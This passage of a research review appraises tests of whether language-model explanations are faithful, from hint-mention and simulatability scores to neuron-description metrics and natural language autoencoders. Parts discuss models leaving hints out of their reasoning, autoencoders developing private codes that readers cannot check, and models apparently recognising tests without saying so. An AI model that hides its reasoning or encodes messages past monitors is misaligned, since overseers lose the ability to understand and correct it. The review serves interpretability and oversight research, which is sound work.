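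They also tested whether models would mention the hint if given more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and, among those that gave the hinted answer, estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this probability rose to nearly 0.9 when *k* was 16. They take this as a sign that compression caused the missing mentions, since more samples wouldn't help if the model were truly unfaithful.

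This inference is weak. If each response mentions the hint with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each response independently has a probability *p* = 0.13 of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* = 16 responses mentions it is 0.89. A model that hid the hint in 87% of its responses would therefore produce the same result as one that ran out of room, and a user normally sees only one response. More samples made little difference for the other two hints, a tag containing the answer and black squares marking it. Chen and colleagues' results don't support the explanation that models run out of room either, because in their tests the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer.

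### Whether the tests only measure consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection, that none of these tests measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, but the tests only compare inputs with outputs. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, or whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and the two might agree on every input anyone has tried. It might even have learned to appear consistent while hiding how it works. Even on a single question, a model that passes could still fail after a change nobody has tried. The bank might alter an applicant's income, debts and postcode, find that the explanation reports every change that matters,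 and never think of altering the time. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this kind of testing to a police officer having to question a suspect for hours before the story breaks down, whereas a test that looked inside the model would be more like a lie detector.

As evidence, they ran eight existing tests on their 11 models and five tasks. On E-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, also found that faithfulness metrics for written explanations can disagree substantially. But disagreement doesn't show that the tests measure consistency. Some of the eight apply to chains of thought and others to explanations written after the answer, so they may be measuring different things. Only trials on models whose reasoning is known could show which tests work.

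The objection is convincing when an explanation passes the test, but less so when it fails. If changing only the time reverses the bank's decision, an explanation that calls the time irrelevant is false, whatever is happening inside the network. An explanation that omits the time is incomplete at best.

### Whether CC-SHAP escapes the objection

CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, doesn't require planting anything. It works in four steps:

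1. Hide many different sets of input words, and calculate from the results how much each word raises or lowers the probability of the answer. This is the word's SHAP value.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the values, ignoring their signs in the sum, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and −1 if they are opposite.

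Suppose the hour, debts and income contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the bank model's refusal, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to its explanation. The score is

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17 / 0.66 = 0.26

This score is low but still positive, even though the explanation depends mainly on the wrong entry. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, most models' average scores were between −0.2 and 0.2. Chat versions usually scored higher than base versions, except among the Falcon models. Parcalabescu and Frank set no cut-off for a faithful explanation, so a score of 0.15 is hard to interpret by itself.

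CC-SHAP avoids part of the problem with planted reasons. It covers every word in the input, so the bank wouldn't have to guess that the hour was worth testing. Its score also stays nearly the same when the model writes a new explanation, while the results of the other tests varied considerably between runs. But SHAP also works by altering inputs and observing outputs, so the objection still applies, and Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency too. It also shares a weakness with Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests, because an answer and an explanation can depend on the same words in quite different ways.

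## Predicting the model's behaviour from its explanation

Another proposed test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model does on related inputs, as a faithful one should. Researchers call the observer's success at this *simulatability*. Suppose the bank's model refused an applicant because she applied at 01:40. Someone who knows this should expect another refusal if she applies at the same hour with smaller debts, and a better chance if she applies at 14:00 with the same debts. Someone who believes the false explanation about debt will expect the opposite. Unlike the hint tests, this test doesn't require researchers to guess which reason to plant or decide what counts as mentioning it.

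### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version, forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output on the same input. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, took the concept from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and pointed out a problem with applying it to written explanations. An explanation such as "the repayments would be too high" reveals that the model refused the loan, so the person can predict the output without learning anything else. Hase and colleagues estimated that even explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time on the CoS-E dataset and 97% on E-SNLI.

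They used a trained copy of T5-Base as the observer and measured how much the explanations raised its accuracy. They then split the explanations into those from which it could recover the answer without seeing the question and those from which it couldn't, and gave the two groups equal weight:

score = ½ × (gain when the explanation gives away the answer + gain when it doesn't)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations give away the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 100 raise it from 70% to 72%. The overall gain is 27.2 points. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (30 + 2)/2 = 16. The adjustment reduces the influence of explanations that give away the answer, but they still contribute 15 of the 16 points.

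### Asking about a different input

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this problem by asking observers to predict the model's answers to other inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, we would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was sensible, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the wrong answer about pork belly.

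For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. An observer then decided which answer, if any, followed from the explanation. They calculated two scores from the questions that the observer could answer:

- *Precision* is the proportion of these questions to which the model gave the answer the observer expected.
- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", because it applies to more varied questions.

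On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly more precise than an explanation written afterwards. As a check, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect very bad explanations. However, it doesn't show how well people would predict the answers without an explanation, so a precision of about 80% is hard to interpret.

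Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.012). People's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result. They conclude that training models to win human approval may not make the models' explanations more precise. This seems slightly too strong, because they compared four explanations of each question, all from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and measured each explanation's precision on at most ten questions. The result suggests that people can't pick out the most predictive of several competent explanations, but plausibility might still distinguish competent explanations from the forced ones.

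*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) later extended the test to tasks where many outputs are acceptable, such as writing a summary. The observer infers a set of possible outputs, and the prediction is correct if the set contains the model's output. An observer could always succeed by including every output, so an input counts only if the explanation narrows the possibilities considerably.

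### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison with no explanation. They tested the self-explanations of 18 language models, which they call reference models, as follows:

1. Ask the reference model a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and get its answer and explanation.
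2. Choose a counterfactual input that differs from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.
3. Show another language model, the predictor, the original question, the reference model's answer and the counterfactual input. Ask it what the reference model will answer.
4. Ask again, this time including the explanation.
5. Ask the reference model the counterfactual question and mark both predictions.

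Mayne and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In most of these, the counterfactual inputs were other records from the same dataset, which avoids the nonsensical inputs that random insertions can produce. But a program generated the moral dilemmas, and they list the employee data as synthetic.

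Their score, *normalised simulatability gain*, is the proportion of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, which means that the predictor's error rate falls by 30%. A gain of 1 means that predictions become perfect, 0 means that accuracy doesn't change, and a negative gain means that the explanations make predictions worse.

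Every model had a positive score, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five predictors. The last column gives the proportion of cases in which all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
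| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Mayne and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3 models, running the commercial ones in January 2026. Newer models have since succeeded these, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

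The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse overall. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

A predictor might do better after reading any sensible discussion of the question, even one unrelated to how the reference model decided. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors related to the models involved.

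| Family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior position. On a counterfactual input with a longer time in the job and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors predicted the model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

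Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations consistently helped predict its behaviour more than explanations borrowed from other models did. They take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the borrowed explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The models that wrote them had no access to the reference model's computation, so most of the gain can't be evidence that a model reported its own process.

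Even the remaining advantage doesn't require a model to observe how it reached a particular answer. For example, GPT-5.2 may tend to treat a short time in a job as a warning sign. This tendency could affect both its answers and its explanations, so the explanations would help us predict its answers even if it wrote them without any record of the original decision.

### When an explanation misleads every predictor

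Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong when given it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a variant of the trolley problem, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue and explained that the car should not actively turn towards pedestrians. When the men and women changed places, both models chose to swerve.

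The new choice contradicts the principle in the explanation, and the models' answers seem to have depended on sex. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but the same reversal in both models is less likely to be. Running each version many times would show whether chance explains the reversals.

An explanation of an income prediction had a different fault, because it left out something that affected the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had not mentioned race or marital status. Because both features changed, we can't tell whether race, marital status or both made the difference. Across the income questions, changing race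 or sex did not make highly misleading explanations more common, while changing education did. The result for race and sex is mildly reassuring about hidden bias in general, but it doesn't make this explanation more accurate.

### Whether the test keeps working as models improve

Mayne and colleagues argue that tests which look for failures become less informative as models improve. If a hint no longer changes a model's answer, it can't be used to test whether the model would report using it, and a test for reasoning mistakes finds nothing when the model makes none. They cite Anthropic's difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Their own test doesn't depend on failures, because even an excellent model should change its answer when the relevant facts change.

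The argument is reasonable, but the loss of signal is not yet general, since hints still changed many answers in Young's tests of open-weight models. The new test could lose its signal for a different reason, because better predictors benefit less from explanations. The three weaker predictors gained about 11 or 12 points from explanations, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained only about 5.

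Dividing by the room for improvement only partly corrects for this. Average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen3-32B as the predictor, a normalised gain of 34%, and from 79.4% to 84.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, a normalised gain of 23%. A developer who switched to a stronger predictor might therefore wrongly conclude that explanations had become less faithful. The five predictors largely agreed on how to rank the reference models, so comparing models using the same predictors is safer than relying on the scores themselves.

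Explanations also reduce the predictors' tendency to expect a change when there is none. When the reference model's answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of the explanations. But a list of reasons for the original answer might make a predictor more likely to stick with that answer, whether or not the reasons were the reference model's own. This could be part of why borrowed explanations worked so well. A useful control would be a predictor told to expect no change unless it had a strong reason.

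### How the choice of inputs affects the score

An explanation of one decision is most useful for predicting similar decisions. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gain fell as Mayne and colleagues let the inputs differ in up to three and then up to five features. More distant inputs may also test the observer's general knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues' study, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the observer has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even with a perfect explanation, the observer has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

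Using real records has the same drawback as in Rawal and colleagues' test, that an explanation can do well without naming the real cause. Suppose the bank's model uses only the hour, and we compare 100 pairs of applicants with different combinations of changes:

| What differs within the pair | Pairs | Model changes its decision | "Debts" predicts a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour and debts | 60 | Yes | Yes |
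| Only debts | 20 | No | Yes |
| Only the hour | 20 | Yes | No |

An observer who believes the false explanation will predict 60 of the 100 pairs correctly. If observers with no explanation predict 50 correctly, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, higher than the smallest Qwen model's score. If both features differed in all 100 pairs, the false explanation would get a perfect score. Unlikely combinations, such as a large loan application at 01:40 from someone with no debts, may be the best inputs for distinguishing the two explanations, even though real records contain few of them.

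### Attributions that can't support predictions

Attributions face a more fundamental difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output for a reference group.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

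SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user who sees only the scores can tell how the output would change if one feature changed slightly. An invented example shows why this may be impossible. Two models estimate risk from debts alone, and the applicant owes 10,000. Half of the reference group owe nothing and half owe 20,000.

| Debts | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
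|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 11,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The reference group's average risk is 0.4 in both models, so both give her debts a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If she pays off 1,000, her risk falls in model A and rises in model B. No rule that uses only the score can give the right advice for both.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user has any rule, even one that involves chance, for deciding from an attribution whether the model behaves in one way near the applicant or in another. Then:

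guaranteed accuracy for the first behaviour + guaranteed accuracy for the second ≤ 1

Here "guaranteed" accuracy means the rule's accuracy on the model where it does worst. A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the score any chosen value. The model must be flexible enough to allow such changes, as neural networks usually are, and the reference group must include someone outside the range being studied.

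The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether someone could tell from the attributions which way a feature should change and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

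The alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. This always works with enough runs, but the number needed grows quickly when several features can change together. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, detecting a small effect from ten pixels more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. The theorem doesn't cover written explanations, which can state directly whether smaller debts would help.

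### Whether the condition is necessary

If the score of +0.2 means that the applicant's risk is 0.2 above the reference group's average, it is true of both models, but it doesn't help anyone predict what would happen if her debts changed a little. So some kinds of explanation can be true without having predictive value, though the score needs it if people use the score as a guide to what would happen, as some do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted scores near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

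A true explanation can also fail because the observer can't use it, as with a printout of the model's weights. Ordinary text may have the same problem. In the Qwen models, short explanations helped predictors more than the chains of thought did, although the chains of thought were over five times as long on average. The chains of thought may have contained less about the models' reasons, or the predictors may have been unable to find the relevant parts.

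Other true explanations describe a process that doesn't apply to nearby inputs, as when the bank's model switches to a different rule at midnight. A model may also choose at random. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had made its choice "arbitrarily". If that was true, no explanation could have let an observer predict its next choice, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't assess such a claim. They estimated that the randomness in Qwen3-32B's answers limited its possible gain to 77.8%, well above the 35.6% they measured.

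A low score is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness unless the explanation is usable, the model behaves consistently on the chosen inputs, and the observer couldn't already predict the outputs. The evidence is stronger when the explanation states a general rule and the model breaks it. For example, "The car should not turn towards pedestrians" applies to all pedestrians, so if a model repeatedly swerves towards men, the rule can't accurately describe how it decides.

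## Text descriptions of neurons and activations

A text can also describe part of a model instead of one of its outputs. A description of a neuron gives the inputs that make it active, such as "times between midnight and five" for a neuron in the bank's network. An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer of a language model computes at one point in a text, and its description gives the information in those numbers. Researchers can't look up the right description in either case, so they again check for conditions that a true description should meet. A description of a neuron should fit the inputs that activate it and no others, and a description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

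### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Researchers have used many metrics to score descriptions of neurons, often without justifying their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues brought 18 of them into one framework, NeuronEval, in which every metric compares how active the neuron is on each input with whether the description fits that input.

In their example, the inputs are six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the first three, so the right description is "pet". Three of the metrics are:

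recall = pictures that activate the neuron and fit the description / pictures that activate the neuron

precision = pictures that activate the neuron and fit the description / pictures that fit the description

intersection over union = pictures that activate the neuron and fit the description / pictures that do either

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
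| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall because both fit every picture that activates the neuron, and "pet" and "dog" have the same precision because the neuron is active for every picture that either word fits. Of the three metrics, only intersection over union gives "pet" a higher score than both "animal" and "dog".

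This matters because perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to measuring recall. Someone who saw the two dogs and the cat would agree that they were all animals, but would not see the bear that makes "animal" a bad description.

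### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of the metrics. Both start from the correct description of a neuron and make it worse:

- In the *missing-labels test*, they pick about half of the inputs that the description fits, at random, and mark them as not fitting. The description is now too narrow.
- In the *extra-labels test*, they mark other random inputs as fitting, until the description covers about twice as many as before. It is now too broad.

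A metric should give the worse description a lower score. It passed if the score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real vision and language models as well as on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for the real models:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
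| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on a "top-and-random" sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1, and the area under the precision–recall curve. F1 and intersection over union always rank descriptions in the same order.

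Most of the failures occurred because neurons are often active on very few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to 5 of 10,000 pictures, and a description fits those five and five others. The description's accuracy is 99.95%, mostly because it correctly excludes 9,990 pictures that don't activate the neuron, but its intersection over union, which ignores those pictures, is only 0.5.

The last row of the table shows how a sound metric can fail because of the inputs researchers choose. In top-and-random sampling, half of the inputs are those that activate the neuron most and the rest are random. Researchers have used it to score descriptions of neurons in language models and of features in sparse autoencoders. It saves money, but a small random sample will seldom include the inputs that a broad description wrongly fits. Another common practice misses descriptions that are too narrow. Some researchers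 have an image generator draw what the description mentions, then check that the neuron responds. If the description is "dog", the generator draws only dogs, so the test doesn't show that the neuron also responds to cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues modelled the tests on Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation checks, and they likewise consider passing necessary but not sufficient. They also compared the metrics on neurons whose concept they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, where each neuron stands for one label. Correlation was best at scoring correct descriptions above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1. But precision, which had failed the tests, averaged 0.80, almost as high as F1 and intersection over union (both 0.81). How much a metric's bias matters probably depends on which incorrect descriptions it is used to rule out.

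Even a metric that passes can show only that the description fits the neuron's activity on the inputs tested. If all the pets had been photographed indoors and all the other animals outdoors, "indoor scenes" would score as well as "pet". A perfect score also doesn't show what effect the neuron has. The bank's neuron might be active for every application between midnight and five without influencing the decision.

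### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach to testing descriptions, which was to build the test into the training. Their method uses two models, both adapted from copies of the language model under study. A *verbaliser* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and a *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Training has four steps:

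1. Collect activations from the language model as it reads ordinary text. For each one, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point, listing what a language model would probably be "thinking about" in order to predict the next words.
2. Train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. Give the verbaliser new activations, and reward it for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets close to the original.
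4. At the same time, train the reconstructor on the verbaliser's new descriptions.

The score is the share of the variation between activations that the rebuilt versions recover:

variance recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that produced the average activation for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The second step usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

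This score does not require the descriptions to be in readable English. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the score rose. The summaries give the verbaliser a readable style to start from, and a penalty in later steps discourages it from moving far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the text's ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

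However, many of the claims in the descriptions were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about people or things named in it and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

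They also acknowledge a more serious limitation. These checks compare claims with the text the model was reading, so they can't test claims about what the model was planning or suspected. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer a likely plan from the subject matter and describe it even if the activation contained no such plan.

The text can easily be plausible without being faithful, because the summaries and the penalty keep it fluent whether or not it is true. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than the paper's.

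### Identifying a state without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text *identifies* it. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then adds a claim that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the added claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can pick out a suspect without knowing what he did on the night of the crime.

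A true claim about a state's role should often help the reconstructor rebuild that state. Activations from a model that is softening bad news presumably differ from those of a model that is reporting it bluntly, so a text that distinguishes the two gives the reconstructor more information. But a false claim can also help, because the reconstructor learns what phrases mean from the verbaliser. If the verbaliser always wrote "estimating the reader's social class" for the same kind of activation, the reconstructor would learn to build that activation from the phrase, and the verbaliser would be rewarded for a false claim.

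The experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how little the score can depend on truth. It trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. These were the results after training:

| Starting summaries | Variance recovered | Claims true of the text |
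|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, recovered 0.67. Training did remove some useless content. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the verbaliser dropped that sentence within the first eighth of the main training. So the score discourages text that carries no information, but a false claim can survive if its wording varies with the activation.

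Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in another autoencoder for a Qwen model of the same size. He changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes made the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. This is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In one control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even allowing for that, most claims probably had no effect on the score. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, which suggests that it depended on the general subject.

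Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on invented stories and market scenes whose contents he knew exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the two models developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could use the true claims but mostly couldn't use the false wording. In their paraphrasing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their much larger models, so it is uncertain how common the codes are outside invented data.

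Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction between identifying and describing more directly. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader and chose between two accounts of an activation. When the wrong account came from a different conversation, it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong account was a copy of the right one with a single false claim, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, we can't rule out that it was guessing. The "right" account was the verbaliser's description, and verbalisers often make false claims. Some of these comparisons may therefore have been between two false accounts, which would push the result towards 50%.

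Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a high score doesn't support the specific claims in a description. But they all concern claims about the text the model was reading. Šekrst and Geld's main worry is claims about what a state does, and nobody has measured how often those are false.

### Changing the state and looking for the predicted effect

Šekrst and Geld contrast rebuilding with *intervention*, in which researchers change an internal state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Their main example is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". A diagram of its internal features suggested that it had first worked out "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered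 "Sacramento".

This test could have refuted the explanation. If the feature had only reflected the fact that Dallas is a large southern city, replacing it should not have produced the capital of California. One limit of the test is that the features came from a second model trained to imitate the first, although the changed answer came from the original. The analysis also takes a lot of work for every prompt. And passing doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one that fits, since Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations of tiny networks passed similar tests.

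Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used intervention too. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, they:

1. Edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
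2. Had the reconstructor build one activation from the original description and another from the edited one.
3. Subtracted the first from the second to get a direction that represented the edit.
4. Added this direction to the model's real activation at the end of the first line, and let the model finish the couplet.

In symbols, where *h* is the real activation, *d* is the direction from the third step and α sets the strength of the change:

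new activation = *h* + α × (length of *h*) × *d* / (length of *d*)

When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the activation at that point can affect the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the verbaliser's description reflected a real plan, because adding a strong "mouse" direction might make a model write about mice even if it had no plan. Making the same edit at a point where the description mentioned no rhyme would help distinguish these possibilities.

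Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this problem, and a second experiment partly avoids it. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded, then asked it for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited the descriptions so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded". Adding the resulting direction produced more odd numbers than adding a random direction, although the edit didn't contain the answer. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have reacted as it would to a prompt announcing a penalty. If so, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The model's behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through the public version.

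### How far other evidence answers the objection

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses, rather than claiming that the score proves them true, and look for other evidence, which they found in each of their case studies. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it answered. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found translated prompts paired with answers still in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a diagram of its internal features supported this.

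This is a good answer for those readings. The Russian case is especially convincing because the description led to a falsifiable prediction about something outside the model. But a few successes don't show how reliable the descriptions are in general. To judge that, we would need to know how many other readings the researchers followed up and how many turned out to be false.

Šekrst and Geld's strongest point is that other evidence is hardest to get where developers most want to use the method, such as finding out whether a model represents itself as being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 sampled points in each of the model's responses and counted a response as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own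 text. The rate generally rose and fell as expected when they altered the model's internal representation of being tested or made the prompts more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking only artificial wording or benchmark format would have risen and fallen in the same way. In the original paper, the method wrongly flagged two of 50 real coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which supports the objection because the descriptions seem to have picked up the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested. Realistic tests and clumsily worded real requests would help separate the two explanations, because a model that suspected a test should react to them differently from one that only noticed the wording.

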